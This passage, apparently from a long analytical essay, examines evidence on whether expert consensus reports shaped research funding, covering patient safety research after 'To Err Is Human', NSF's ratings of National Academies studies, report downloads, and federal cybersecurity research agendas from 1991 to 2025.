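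Much of the money also went to building the field before it could produce findings. AHRQ funded only three applicants as full centers of excellence, a sign that few experienced teams existed. It gave another 19 groups developmental grants, which they spent partly on a year of planning. Six other projects dealt with education and dissemination. Leape and Berwick credit the program with bringing hundreds of new investigators into patient safety research. This suggests that it did more than fund people already in the field, though new investigators take time to publish.

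Some of the increase was probably existing work under a new label. AHRQ funded 21 projects on working conditions and 11 on clinical computing, and some of them might otherwise have appeared under another heading. Reviewers who read only titles and abstracts cannot detect this relabeling, even if they don't know the hypothesis.

### Six consensus conferences at the NIH

The NIH's consensus development conferences are a better guide to the usual effect of expert statements than a single famous report, because they are closer to a sample that nobody chose for its success. The conferences produced evidence-based guidance on disputed medical questions for researchers, doctors and the public. *Impact of the National Institutes of Health Consensus Development Program* (Portnoy, Miller and colleagues, 2007) examined six conferences held between 1998 and 2001. For each topic, it compared the three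 years before the conference with the three years after.

They counted research initiatives, which included calls for applications or proposals, other program announcements and notices, and funded grants for projects that investigators had proposed themselves. They searched the grant databases for everything relevant to each conference's topic and found that initiatives increased for five of the six conferences and stayed level for the sixth. They also asked the conference coordinators and program directors at the institutes which new initiatives were specific to the conference. When they counted only those, initiatives increased for two of the six.

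For at least three topics, then, research grew but the institutes' staff did not identify enough new initiatives to explain it. The extra research might have happened anyway, or the conference might have influenced people who did not notice, had forgotten or had left. The second explanation is plausible, since few of Weiss's officials could name a specific use of research either, and Portnoy and colleagues wanted the institutes to participate more fully in future evaluations. Two and five are not reliable lower and upper limits for the true number, because staff can also credit a conference with a program they had already planned, and research can stay level on a topic where it would otherwise have declined.

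The study had no control group, which is a serious weakness for these years. *Provenance and Funding of Extremely Cited Biomedical Articles* notes that the NIH's budget rose markedly between 1998 and 2004. The same Senate Appropriations Committee report that recommended $50 million for medical errors recommended an extra $2.7 billion for the NIH, an increase of about 15 percent in one year. Initiatives on most medical topics were probably increasing, and raw totals do not correct for that, unlike the rates in the patient safety study.

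If each topic had an even chance of rising, at least five of six would rise about 11 percent of the time by luck. If 80 percent of all NIH topics were growing, that would happen about 66 percent of the time. The 80 percent is an illustration, but a figure like it is plausible. Portnoy and colleagues concluded that the conferences appear to stimulate research. Their database count is weak evidence for this, and the new initiatives that staff could point to on two topics are somewhat better evidence.

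The researchers could easily have formed a comparison group by matching each conference topic with one or two other topics of similar size at the same institute. They could then have counted initiatives on those topics in the same years.

### Later counts of patient safety research

A later analysis of 12,415 publications on medical errors, *First, Do No Harm (Gone Wrong)*, covers a much longer period. It describes slow linear growth until 1999, exponential growth from 2000 to 2010, and faster linear growth after that. The timing is consistent with an effect of the report, but the trend for one topic can't distinguish that effect from the effects of anything else that began around 2000.

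Liang and colleagues covered 1995 to 2014 and added a second event, the 2009 economic stimulus law, which increased research budgets without a new consensus report. They estimated that the number of patient safety grants rose about 3.6-fold after *To Err Is Human* and by 17 percent after the stimulus. The difference supports the idea that the report affected patient safety research in a way that a general increase in funding did not.

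Liang and colleagues' results for publications are harder to interpret. They estimate a jump of only 12 percent after the report, compared with 64 percent in the 2006 study, and a jump of 75 percent after the stimulus. The earlier team identified papers by reading abstracts, while Liang and colleagues relied on a few index terms. Research paid for by the stimulus could not have appeared in journals immediately, so the 75 percent jump in 2009 must have some other cause, perhaps a change in how MEDLINE's indexers labeled articles. Something similar could also have distorted the estimate for 1999. Both studies found that publications rose, but the size of the sudden jump depends heavily on how the papers were identified.

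Two other studies looked at what kind of research followed. St.Pierre and colleagues analyzed 20,494 documents from 2000 to 2019 that cited *To Err Is Human*. They found relatively little research on incident reporting or on a systems approach to safety, although both were central to the committee's aims and Congress had reserved almost half of the 2001 money for reporting projects. They also argue that the report narrowed the debate by favoring the psychologist James Reason's theory of error over equally valid ones.

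Anesthesiology had a head start in patient safety research, as its researchers had been studying errors since 1978 and had worked with safety specialists from outside medicine. Neuhaus, Grawe and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of “To Err Is Human” on patient safety in anesthesiology*, examined 1,036 anesthesiology papers that cited the report. The number published each year rose until 2012 and then declined. Over the two decades, the topics became more managerial, and collaboration with the outside specialists dwindled. If the report caused these changes, it may have made one of the more advanced areas of patient safety research worse.

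These citation studies cannot show that the report steered research. They have no "before" period, because nobody could cite the report until it was published, and they leave out patient safety papers that never mention it. Neuhaus and colleagues assume that a paper citing the report was probably influenced by it, but many authors may cite it only for the number of deaths.

General searches of the web, PubMed and arXiv found no comparable before-and-after study of a consensus report on the risks of an emerging technology, though one may exist in a specialist literature. Such a study would be feasible in cybersecurity, where the NSF publishes its awards, or in nanotechnology, where researchers could compare grants for safety research with other grants for research on the same materials.

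## Funders' ratings and citation counts

A funder can also ask its own staff which academy reports mattered. This is cheaper than a before-and-after study and much less reliable, but it can cover ordinary reports and failures as well as famous successes. NSF tried it in 2018 on the studies, workshops and other activities it had paid the academies to run. According to *Impact Assessments*, a presentation by Iacono, the head of NSF's Office of Integrative Activities, managers had worried about the cost of this work since at least September 2015, when NSF paused its dealings with the academies for 60 days to sort out its procedures. A team of 13 staff from across NSF carried out the evaluation in two parts.

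### What NSF counted

In the first part, NSF collected four figures for each report. The first was the number of copies downloaded or sold in print up to September 2016. The second was an Altmetric score, which a private company calculates from attention in the news and on social media. The other two were the number of citations in NSF's own program descriptions and grant solicitations, and the number of mentions in documents on the White House and Congress websites.

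Of these, only the citations in solicitations bear directly on what gets studied, and even they are hard to interpret. A 2016 report on NSF's advanced computing infrastructure was cited in one solicitation, one White House document and two congressional documents within months of its release. NSF staff partly credited it for a later solicitation for a leading supercomputing facility. But NSF had commissioned the report to help plan its own computing program, so it might well have issued a similar solicitation anyway.

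NSF concluded that its measures of impact did not depend on the size of the award. A $200,000 workshop on successful schools for science and mathematics led to a report that was mentioned in three solicitations, two White House documents and seven documents from Congress, a better record than many of the largest awards had. A few cheap successes don't rule out a modest advantage for larger awards, but they show that projects with small budgets can get noticed.

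Reports for broad audiences scored higher than those for a single discipline, such as those from the academies' computer science board. These scores are a poor way to judge a research agenda, which may only need to reach the few dozen people who write grant calls and review applications.

The Altmetric scores have even less to do with research policy. Iacono's presentation gave the details for two reports. For one, Altmetric counted 845 Twitter users, 48 news outlets and no policy sources. For the other, it counted 275 Twitter users, 18 news outlets and one policy source. NSF combined the Altmetric score with the citations and mentions into one overall score, giving the citations and mentions more weight, partly because the Altmetric numbers were so much larger. Other weights could have produced a different ranking.

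NSF called these measures crude proxies. It also thought the citations and mentions understated the reports' contribution, because many policy documents do not cite their sources formally and the team missed references that did not give a report's title.

### The awards that staff rated highest and lowest

For the second part, the team asked NSF's directorates, each of which funds a group of related fields, which of their awards to the academies had the most and the least impact, and why. Most of the awards they named were for consensus studies. On average, the 20 high-impact studies lasted 22 months and cost $475,733, while the eight low-impact studies lasted 30 months and cost $543,221. Another three, whose impact the staff considered uncertain, averaged 26 months and $433,118.

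The low-impact studies therefore lasted 36 percent longer than the high-impact ones but cost only 14 percent more. If they had simply been bigger projects, their cost would probably have risen about as much as their duration. It seems more likely that they ran late on much the same budget. NSF warned against no-cost extensions, which give a project more time without more money, when the delay would severely limit its impact. But with only eight low-impact studies, two long ones could account for the whole difference, for example if six studies took 22 months and two took 54.

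The team also counted how many explanations mentioned each of eight factors. Some of the names below follow Iacono's wording.

| What staff mentioned | All awards | High impact | Low impact | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty or insight of the recommendations | 33 | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| Specific, actionable recommendations | 28 | 22 | 6 | 0 |
| Timing | 17 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Quality of the chair or committee | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
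| Clarity and focus of the charge | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Community interest | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Collaboration or joint funding | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Fit with other reports | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

When staff mentioned a factor for a high-impact award, they usually meant that it was present and had helped, but for a low-impact award they usually meant that it was missing. The 8 in the first row of the low-impact column is therefore the number of awards whose poor results staff typically blamed on a lack of novel recommendations. Similarly, 12 high-impact awards were timely, and four low-impact awards were late or badly timed.

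Comparing the two columns directly is also misleading, because the directorates named roughly 30 high-impact awards and only about ten low-impact ones. Staff mentioned novelty for about the same share of awards in each group, and the same is true of timing. But they praised the charge of only about one in ten high-impact awards, while they faulted the charge of around half the low-impact ones. Perhaps a vague charge can ruin a study, but a clear one does little by itself to make it influential.

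Some of the explanations describe changes in research funding. Staff said that *Basic Research Opportunities in the Earth Sciences* triggered major changes in NSF's earth sciences division, including EarthScope, a project to study the structure of the North American continent, and observatories for the "critical zone" between bedrock and the treetops. They also said the report had pointed to work in the field that NSF could build on, so it is unclear how many of these changes NSF would have funded without it. The ocean sciences survey *Sea Change* dealt with ships and observatories whose running costs left less money for the rest of the budget, and it led to adjustments that kept the facilities open. An agency may find it hard to cut back facilities with loyal users unless an outside committee recommends it.

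Other explanations are much weaker. Staff rated a study of undergraduate data science as high-impact while its committee was still working, and they chose a study of engineering research centers partly because it would "potentially change" how the centers do research.

### How far to trust the ratings

The raters worked for NSF, the sponsor, so they knew best what it had done with a report. But they also had reasons to defend studies they had helped to commission, and a report that argued for a bigger NSF budget would look like a success to them. The directorates also chose which awards to nominate and left out studies they found unremarkable, so the 20 successes and eight failures do not mean that 71 percent of academy studies succeed.

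A bigger problem is that the same people supplied both the outcome and the explanation. Officials will probably remember a report's recommendations as insightful if they know it led to a new program, and may remember them as vague if they know nothing happened. NSF could have avoided this by asking readers who did not know the outcome to judge how novel and specific the recommendations were. Until somebody does that, the top two rows of the table are weak evidence.

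The durations are better evidence, because award records don't depend on memory. But the same problem may cause both a study's delay and its lack of influence. Committee members who disagree take longer and write blander text. An unclear charge can lead to months of argument about what the sponsor wanted. A sponsor who has lost interest may let the schedule slip and then ignore the report. In each case, a shorter deadline would not have made the report more influential. Examining studies delayed by outside events, such as a government shutdown, could help show whether delay itself reduces influence.

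The directorates also had no common definition of impact. Two program directors disagreed about an award for the second phase of a study on foundational science in cybersecurity. One considered it highly successful because people around the world had downloaded the report so often, and because it had inspired several further studies at the academies and outside government. Neither reason was a change in the research that NSF funded. The other director strongly disagreed and questioned the study's value to a broader audience. Given how much they disagreed, different raters would probably have given some of the other studies different ratings.

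NSF still drew practical lessons. It urged the academies to develop formats that produce results in six months to a year, and to keep multi-year studies for subjects with lasting policy interest. It wanted proposals to state the intended impact and the opportunities for achieving it. It also told the academies that recommending more money is useless if the chance to increase the budget has passed. Most of this advice is easy to follow and would be sensible even if the ratings were only partly right. Shorter studies are the exception, because a committee with less time to gather evidence and settle its differences may produce a weaker consensus.

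### A larger sample of reports

In *Institutional Determinants of the Usage of Scientific and Technical Information in Policymaking*, Kao, Youtie and colleagues (2015), also with NSF funding, examined 589 National Research Council reports that nobody had nominated. These were the one-off committee studies published from 2005 to 2012, excluding workshops and long-running series. The researchers spent about a year coding what the reports cited, then looked for briefings to Congress and references to the reports in congressional documents.

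Youtie, Bozeman and colleagues (2017) found in the final article, *Credibility and use of scientific and technical information in policy making*, that nearly half of the reports were explicitly conveyed to Congress. The amount of published science a report cited made no significant difference to whether it was conveyed. Conveyance is a low bar for influence, because a briefing shows only that the academies told Congress about a report, not that anyone there used it.

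In the earlier conference paper, Kao and colleagues found that reports citing more science were less likely to reach Congress. This may be because Congress is more likely to hear about studies it authorized, and those tended to cite less science, as Youtie, Bozeman and colleagues reported in *Tech Mining Cited References to Understand the Influence of Journal Articles*. Kao and colleagues also found that committees with diverse expertise had less policy impact than homogeneous ones. Diverse committees may write weaker recommendations, but the difference could also arise because broad problems tend to need diverse committees and are harder to act on.

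A report's citations may not measure how well the evidence supports it. Some people told the researchers that their committees had looked for literature to support what they already wanted to say, or had added references because a reviewer asked for them.

The group also interviewed 41 National Research Council executives, staff and committee members. From these interviews, Bozeman, Youtie and colleagues (2019) concluded in *When Is Science Used in Science Policy?* that a report's timing relative to political agendas, who requested it, and the roles of staff and the committee's chair all mattered more to its use than the amount of science in it. This supports NSF's findings on timing and chairs, and it comes from the people who produce the reports rather than those who pay for them. The agreement makes the findings somewhat more credible, but bad timing is a convenient explanation for both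 groups because it implies that neither did poor work.

Two members of the academies' own staff used a stricter measure by checking whether the government did what committees recommended. DiStefano and Zeitler (2023), in *Implementation of National Academies’ study recommendations*, compared the recommendations of three reports on car fuel economy, from 2002, 2011 and 2015, with later laws, regulations and other public information. Agencies had implemented 10 of 17 recommendations on how to assess vehicle technology, but none on changing the laboratory tests that measure fuel economy. Some recommendations took years to implement. The 2011 committee advised regulators to simulate whole vehicles by computer, the 2015 committee repeated the advice, and regulators adopted it in a 2020 rule.

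This is better evidence than a download or a citation, though it does not show that the regulators would have acted differently without the advice. Conditions were also unusually favorable, since Congress had ordered the studies and the main regulator had sponsored them. The method is least reliable for recommendations to do research. DiStefano and Zeitler classed a recommendation as "uncertain" if the public record would not necessarily show whether an agency had followed it, giving advice to research a topic as their example. Their totals count these cases as not implemented, so they could miss research that an agency started because of a report.

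### Citations in policy documents

Overton, a database of documents written by or for policymakers, makes it possible to count policy citations automatically, but the counts are patchy. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined 17.5 million documents in the database and found that Overton had detected references to other policy documents in only 10.6 percent of them, and references to scholarly work in 7.7 percent. The rates vary with the year, country, language and subject. A report on health may therefore have more policy citations than a report on computing partly because Overton covers the two subjects differently.

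Overton is especially likely to undercount citations of old reports, because it mainly collects documents from 2009 onward and can match a policy reference only to a document it has already indexed. A search for citations of *Trust in Cyberspace* would miss many from the report's first ten years, when program officers were most likely to be using it. A low count in Overton is therefore weak evidence that officials ignored a report.

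A high count has a different weakness, because some of the citations will be symbolic and an automatic count cannot separate them from the rest. In *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*, Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026) studied 1.2 million government documents that cited at least one source. Just over half cited only policy sources, and 80 percent of all references to policy sources were to documents by government agencies. They treat the citations partly as signals of what governments regard as legitimate evidence, in documents that governments use to justify their decisions.

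### Who downloads academy reports

The academies have let people download their reports free since 2011, and they ask each person how they will use the file. Hicks, Zullo and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread use of National Academies consensus reports by the American public*, analyzed 6.6 million US downloads from June 2003 to February 2020 and the 1.6 million answers collected from 2011 on. They had first removed duplicates, automated downloads and some foreign traffic, which together made up a fifth of the raw total. Anyone who treats raw download counts as a sign of success, as one of the program directors may have done for the cybersecurity study, could therefore be counting automated downloads as readers.

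To sort the answers, Hicks and colleagues drew up 64 categories of use and had two people classify each comment in a sample. They trained BERT, a language model, on the comments both people had put in the same category, and used it to classify the rest. When it sorted test comments into six broad groups, it got 89 percent right. It probably did worse on the full set, which includes the ambiguous comments the two people disagreed on.

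Education and research accounted for 48 percent of the answers, including 20 percent for research, 15 percent for students and 10 percent for teachers preparing courses. Another 18 percent concerned governance, which included public health, transportation and nonprofit work as well as legislation. General information-gathering made up 17 percent, personal interest 10 percent and professional use 6 percent. Hicks and colleagues found hospital chaplains reading about death, veterans preparing disability claims, and novelists researching severe space weather. About 7 percent of downloads came from federal government email addresses, though some officials probably used personal accounts.

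The answers record what people intended when they clicked, not what they did later. Many are too short to be informative, and the most common was the single word "research". Still, the sample is very large and is good evidence that academy reports have many readers outside universities and government. Hicks and colleagues argue that this interest justifies the public money spent on the reports. That argument is reasonable if the aim is to inform the public.

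The number of people who read or download a report does not show that it steers research. A teacher can use a report to plan better lessons, or a nurse to improve a patient's care, without changing what anyone studies or funds. Researchers who download a report may only want a reference for a project they have already chosen. The number of readers also matters little when a few officials control the grant calls.

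Public readers could affect research indirectly. Some students might choose a research topic because of a report they read for a class, and voters might press Congress to fund research on a topic, but nobody can detect this from what people write in a download form. *Priorities for Research to Reduce the Threat of Firearm-Related Violence* has the title that most plainly announces a research agenda among the 25 most downloaded reports. It had about 20,000 downloads. Hicks and colleagues list gun violence among the main concerns of people who downloaded reports for personal reasons, so many of those copies may have gone to readers with no say over research.

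*To Err Is Human* ranks eighth on the list with 36,000 downloads, although there is far better evidence that it affected research funding than there is for most reports. *A Framework for K-12 Science Education*, which became the basis for widely adopted teaching standards, had 206,000. The counts begin in June 2003, so all 36,000 downloads came after Congress gave AHRQ the money for patient safety research.

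## Cybersecurity research funding after the academy reports

Academy committees have recommended cybersecurity research since 1991, so the field offers a longer test of committee advice than patient safety does. Enough budgets and grant records are public to trace some of the funding. Without a count of grants before and after the reports, the evidence is mostly the order of events and the similarities between documents.

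### The agendas of 1991 and 1999

*Computers at Risk*, a 1991 National Research Council report, warned that the country had so far relied on a shortage of capable and motivated attackers and that this luck would soon run out, according to excerpts in the council's *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* (2002). The committee behind the report also thought that most buyers knew too little about attacks to pay for protection. It called for common security standards and federal support for research. Committees in 1999 and 2001 repeated the call for research.

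DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began an information security program in 1994, according to the National Research Council's *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (2007). The 1991 report could have led to the program, but the growth of the Internet would explain the timing just as well, and three years is a long time for a single report to take effect.

Fred Schneider's committee, which wrote the National Research Council's *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), was better placed to influence funders. DARPA and the NSA had asked for the study, and the committee addressed its research agenda mainly to them. DARPA was then spending about $40 million a year on Information Survivability, its main program in this area. The NSA's research office, R2, had more than 100 staff and a contracting budget in the tens of millions of dollars.

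The committee thought DARPA pressed researchers too hard for quick results that industry could use. It also thought the agency paid too little attention to containing hostile programs so that they cannot damage the rest of a system, defending against denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with requests), and building the infrastructure that lets strangers exchange and check cryptographic keys. R2, by contrast, struggled to recruit good researchers, and many academics distrusted the NSA.

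In 1997, a presidential commission proposed raising federal spending on information assurance research from about $250 million a year to $1 billion by fiscal year 2004. Schneider's committee had seen no published rationale for such a large increase and thought it unnecessary, because training new researchers takes years. It favored slower growth spread over a longer period, along with more university training. Experts seldom argue that their own field should get less money than someone has proposed, so this advice deserves some weight.

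Neither kind of growth seems to have happened. In July 2004 Douglas Maughan, a program manager at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told another academy committee that cybersecurity research had received around $300 million a year for the previous decade. If the two figures count the same things, which is uncertain, spending rose about 20 percent in seven years, roughly as fast as prices.

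### Trustworthy systems from untrustworthy components

Schneider's committee called a system trustworthy if it does what people expect, and nothing else, despite accidents, operators' mistakes and attacks. Large networks rarely meet this standard because their builders assemble them from commercial software that they cannot control or fully inspect. The committee's most distinctive idea was to accept that the parts would be flawed and look for ways to combine them into a system more trustworthy than any of its parts.

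Replication is the simplest method. Suppose three computers perform the same calculation and the system accepts the majority answer. If each computer is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least two fail together. The probability of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,400. Companies already sold fault-tolerant computers that used replication to survive hardware faults.

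Attacks are harder to survive because the failures they cause are not independent. If all three computers run the same program, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can break all three. If there is a 1 percent chance that the attacker knows such a flaw, the system fails 1 percent of the time, just as a single computer would. The committee therefore wanted research on diversity, meaning ways to make the copies differ enough that one attack will not work on all of them. This is difficult because programs that do the same job may contain the same mistakes even when different people write them.

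The committee also suggested research on systems that watch for intruders, and on systems that give up some functions under attack to preserve the essential ones. It wanted researchers to stop pursuing "absolute security" and assume that weaknesses will always exist. In its view, designers can still move those weaknesses to places where attackers are less likely to exploit them or will do less harm. The committee acknowledged that few researchers had pursued these ideas vigorously, and it called some of the newer ones highly speculative.

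### What DARPA did next

DARPA's later programs look much like this agenda. According to the National Research Council's 2007 report, the agency expanded its information security work in 1999 and funded six programs between then and 2003. One aimed to keep critical military functions running during a cyberattack, another to keep networks operating after an attack had succeeded, and a third to build highly secure operating systems from separate parts. In 2004 DARPA started Self-Regenerative Systems, which supported 11 projects. One of its four subjects was code diversity, meant to keep attackers from exploiting the same flaw on every machine. Schneider's committee had called for research on a similar question.

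There are three reasons to doubt that *Trust in Cyberspace* caused this. The 2007 report describes the programs without connecting them to the earlier report. Previous DARPA programs had worked on building trustworthy systems from less trustworthy components, so the committee may have gotten the idea from DARPA. Sami Saydjari, who worked at DARPA, was among the experts who advised the committee. Other events also encouraged such research, including the 1997 presidential commission and a 1998 presidential directive on protecting critical infrastructure.

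It is also very unlikely that a report published in 1999 caused an expansion in the same year, because federal agencies plan their budgets more than a year ahead. If the study affected the expansion, it probably did so through the interim report of April 1997 or through conversations with DARPA staff while the committee was working. DARPA's internal plans from 1997 and 1998 might show whether it did.

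The expansion did not last. The six programs began winding down in 2003 and had all ended by early 2005. Many of DARPA's security staff left, and the agency did not replace them. Much of the remaining work was classified. In 2005 a presidential advisory committee found that DARPA was putting very little, if any, of its large cybersecurity budget into fundamental research, and the National Research Council's 2007 committee saw no sign of a significant change. Schneider's committee, which DARPA sponsored, had asked the agency for more long-term research, but within about six years DARPA was doing nearly the opposite.

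### The academies' verdict in 2002

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the academies' Computer Science and Telecommunications Board reread seven of its reports from the previous decade that dealt with security. It concluded in *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* that "not much has changed with respect to security as it is practiced" and that the country's ability and willingness to respond had, on balance, worsened relative to the threat.

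The conclusion that little had changed was the board's judgment, not a measurement. The board had an interest in reaching it, because it meant the board's old recommendations were still relevant and worth republishing. But it also meant that a decade of the board's advice had achieved little in practice, which organizations do not usually admit unprompted.

The verdict concerns how companies and agencies protected their computers, not what researchers studied. The board thought much better security was possible without any new technology. Many weaknesses persisted because the people responsible had not installed a known fix. Tools for checking that computers were set up correctly were "miserably inadequate", but the board said building better ones required careful engineering, not research. Earlier, the government had demanded secure systems and industry had produced them, but agencies refused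 to buy them because they were slower and did less than ordinary ones. The reports could therefore have changed a good deal of research without making computers noticeably safer, so a lack of progress in practice is weak evidence that they failed to steer research.

### The 2002 Act and the Cyber Trust program

Congress passed the Cyber Security Research and Development Act in November 2002. In the law's opening findings, Congress said that computer security lacked long-term research funding and coordination and had too few outstanding researchers. Schneider's committee had also complained about short-term funding and the small number of researchers, but most people in the field would probably have said the same, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the drafters relied on the committee's report.

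The bill's timing fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window better than it fits a direct response to any report. The White House budget office had issued a statement on the bill by February 5, 2002, less than five months after September 11. The attacks had created demand for many kinds of security measures, and by then the academies had been publishing recommendations on computer security for a decade. Those reports may have helped legislators decide what to put in the bill, but they had not been enough to produce such a law before the attacks.

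The Act authorized $40 million for NSF's cybersecurity research in fiscal year 2004 and $46 million in 2005, with separate sums for research centers. It also assigned programs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Appropriations never matched the authorized levels at either agency. In 2001, the institute had awarded nine research grants under a program for protecting critical infrastructure. That program lapsed even though the Act called for the institute to support research fellowships.

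Still, the National Science Foundation (NSF) set up its Cyber Trust program in response to the law, as the National Research Council reported in 2007. The *Cyber Trust Program Solicitation*, which invited proposals for 2004, made every award subject to the law. Single researchers and small groups could receive up to $175,000 a year, teams up to $750,000, and large centers $1 million to $2 million. NSF wanted work on economics, law and human behavior as well as technology, and every proposal had to include education.

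The call described trustworthiness as "a system property", much as Schneider's committee had, and the program's name resembles the title of the committee's report. But the call's description of the program credits the law and no academy report. By 2004 the word "trustworthy" was common in the field. The committee may have changed how people talked about security, which would be conceptual influence, or the report and the call may both just use language that was already common among researchers.

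NSF's Cyber Trust program had about $30 million in 2004, including money for centers. The law authorized $40 million without counting centers, so the program fell at least a quarter short. It was expected to receive the same amount in 2005, at least a third less than the law authorized. These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the shortfall, because NSF also funded cybersecurity research through other programs. By 2007, Cyber Trust had made more than 100 grants, and the other programs had supported more than 100 additional projects.

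Congress cut NSF's total budget to $5.47 billion for fiscal 2005, over $60 million less than the year before and $227 million less than the president had requested, according to Nextgov's *Advisory panel recommends more federal R&D spending* (2005). A law encouraging one kind of research could do little while the agency's whole budget was shrinking.

Money was so short that the program funded only 8 percent of proposals and 6 percent of the money requested in its first year, according to Route Fifty's *NSF has less R&D money under new budget* (2004). In 2006 the success rate was about 12 percent, but Karl Levitt, the program's manager, told the National Research Council's committee that NSF had achieved this by making no awards to centers that year and giving successful applicants much less than they asked for. Awards still came to less than 8 percent of the money requested, so NSF was mostly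 spreading the same sum over more people.

The rate rose to 20 percent in 2007. The 2007 report attributes the rise mainly to a larger budget of $34 million, but it also says the budget was already that size from 2004 to 2006, and elsewhere gives the 2004 budget as about $30 million. The report also mentions that centers again received no awards, which may explain more of the rise than the budget does.

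The worry in 1999 was that the field had too few researchers to absorb a large increase in funding. By 2004 NSF was rejecting more than nine in ten proposals, which suggests that money had become the tighter limit, though many of the rejected proposals may have been poor. A DHS program that began in 2004 gives better evidence, because it could afford only about half of the proposals its reviewers had judged worth pursuing.

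### The request for $90 million

The next attempt to raise the budget came from the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, a group of executives and academics appointed by the president. The White House science office asked it to examine federal research on cybersecurity. Its report, *Cyber Security* (2005), found that agencies had shifted toward short-term, military and often classified work, and called for more fundamental research on civilian systems.

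The advisory committee recommended that NSF's budget in this area "be increased by $90 million annually". The National Research Council's 2007 report mistakenly describes this as a total of $90 million. OODA Loop, a security news site, reported that the budget was $58 million at the time and would be $148 million under the proposal, a difference of $90 million. The committee was therefore asking NSF to spend about two and a half times as much.

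It also estimated that American universities had fewer than 250 active cybersecurity specialists. The increase would have come to at least $360,000 a year for each specialist, more than twice the average Cyber Trust grant to a single researcher or small group. Schneider's committee had raised this problem of absorbing new money. The 2005 committee proposed using stable funding to attract newcomers and at least double the number of researchers by the end of the decade. That was reasonable, but it was a reason to raise the budget over several years instead of all at once.

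By 2007, NSF's cybersecurity funding had still not reached the recommended level. The president's request for 2006 raised a budget line at NSF partly to support Cyber Trust, but NSF's total for all networking and information technology research rose by only $8 million, according to NITRD, the federal program that coordinates this research across agencies. The Bush administration disbanded the advisory committee in June 2005, about three months after it submitted the report, and later gave its role to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The timing alone does not show that the report was the reason, but disbanding the committee meant that it could no longer press for the increase.

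The advisory committee's cheaper recommendation, that agencies strengthen the working group coordinating their security research and bring it into NITRD, fared better. Agencies could reorganize a working group themselves, but a $90 million increase needed approval from Congress. By April 2006 a working group that reported partly to NITRD had written a federal research plan, which it described as responding to the committee's report, among other documents. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, counted the group and its plan as progress but noted that agencies still lacked the detailed research agenda that a White House strategy had called for in 2003.

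### Three lists that agree

The 2005 report named ten priorities for research. That November, the INFOSEC Research Council, a forum of federal agencies that funded security research, published its *Hard Problem List* of eight problems. The interagency group's federal plan, published five months later, compared its top priorities with those in the other two documents and called the close alignment "particularly noteworthy". All three gave high priority to authentication, secure software engineering, detection of attacks, testbeds, metrics and privacy, though they described them in different ways.

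The agreement is roughly what one would expect if the advisory committee's report had shaped the plan, which came later and was plainly written by people who had read the report. But one would also expect it if a single community of experts had written down its shared opinions three times.

The groups that wrote the lists overlapped. The research council's members came from the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and civilian agencies that funded security research, and officials from many of the same organizations wrote the federal plan. The agreement between the council's list and the plan is therefore hardly independent confirmation. The advisory committee's co-chair, Edward Lazowska, and David Patterson, who served on its cybersecurity subcommittee, had both sat on the academies' computing board when it oversaw *Trust in Cyberspace*. Schneider's committee had thanked Lazowska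 for feedback. The subcommittee also reviewed the findings of past reports, according to the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee's *Presentation of Draft Findings and Recommendations* (2004).

Many of the priorities were older than the 2005 report. The research council had published its first list of hard problems in 1995. In January 2003, a consortium of universities, government laboratories and nonprofit organizations published a list of eight neglected areas. The list included metrics, forensics, recovery from attacks, and legal and economic questions, all of which reappeared among the advisory committee's ten. Between 2002 and 2006, at least seven documents set out research needs in cybersecurity, and the National Research Council's 2007 committee found several of the same areas in nearly all the work it reviewed.

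The shared topics were also common priorities. Almost any security expert asked in 2005 would have mentioned authentication and secure software. The federal plan included at least two items from the research council's list that were not headings in the advisory committee's list: insider threats and information provenance (keeping track of where data came from). But the plan covered about 50 topics, so it would probably have included them anyway.

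The most likely explanation is therefore shared beliefs, with some influence of one document on the next. The two are hard to separate because people who work on more than one report can carry ideas between them. If Weiss was right about how research affects policy, the academies' early reports may have helped form the consensus that later lists recorded, though the lists alone are not enough evidence of this.

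Even a list that everyone accepts may not redirect much money. An official with funds for a few dozen grants a year can justify almost any of them under a plan with 50 topics. In 2007 NSF's grants covered many of the plan's categories, but some categories received much more attention than others. A shorter list that also named topics to drop would have made it easier to tell whether funders followed it.

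### Which problems persist

The research council became dormant, and 20 years passed before the National Academies wrote a successor to its list. *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) names ten problems and concludes that many of those listed in 1995 and 2005 remain unsolved, in theory or in practice. The table matches some of the topics across four documents, but only approximately, because each committee divided the field differently.

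| Topic | *Trust in Cyberspace*, 1999 | Advisory committee, 2005 | *Hard Problem List*, 2005 | *Cyber Hard Problems*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building secure systems from many parts | Trustworthy systems from untrustworthy components | Secure software engineering, holistic security | Scalable secure systems | Secure development, secure composition |
| Measuring security | Useful metrics thought unlikely | Metrics and benchmarks | Metrics for large organizations | Risk assessment and trust |
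| Detecting and surviving attacks | Monitoring and response | Monitoring, recovery, forensics | Understanding and tracing attacks | Operational security |
| Proving identity | Cryptographic authentication | Authentication | Global identity management | Part of human–system interactions |
| Keeping services available | Denial-of-service attacks | No separate heading | Time-critical systems | No separate heading |
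| Incentives to provide security | Market failure | Nontechnical issues | None | Economic incentives |
| Artificial intelligence | None | None | None | AI as an emerging capability |

Four topics appear in some form in every column: building secure systems from many parts, measuring security, detecting and surviving attacks, and proving identity. A problem can stay on a list for decades because nobody paid for research on it, because the research was too hard, or because companies did not use the results, so the repetition does not by itself show that funders ignored the lists.

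Security seems to be truly hard to measure. Schneider's committee predicted in 1999 that nobody was likely to develop useful measures of it, because any formal model behind them would be incomplete. A product that resists every known attack may still fall to one that nobody has thought of. Measurement was still unsolved in 2025, and the 2025 committee thought this made other problems worse. Customers who cannot tell which product is safer will not pay extra for it, so companies have less reason to improve security.

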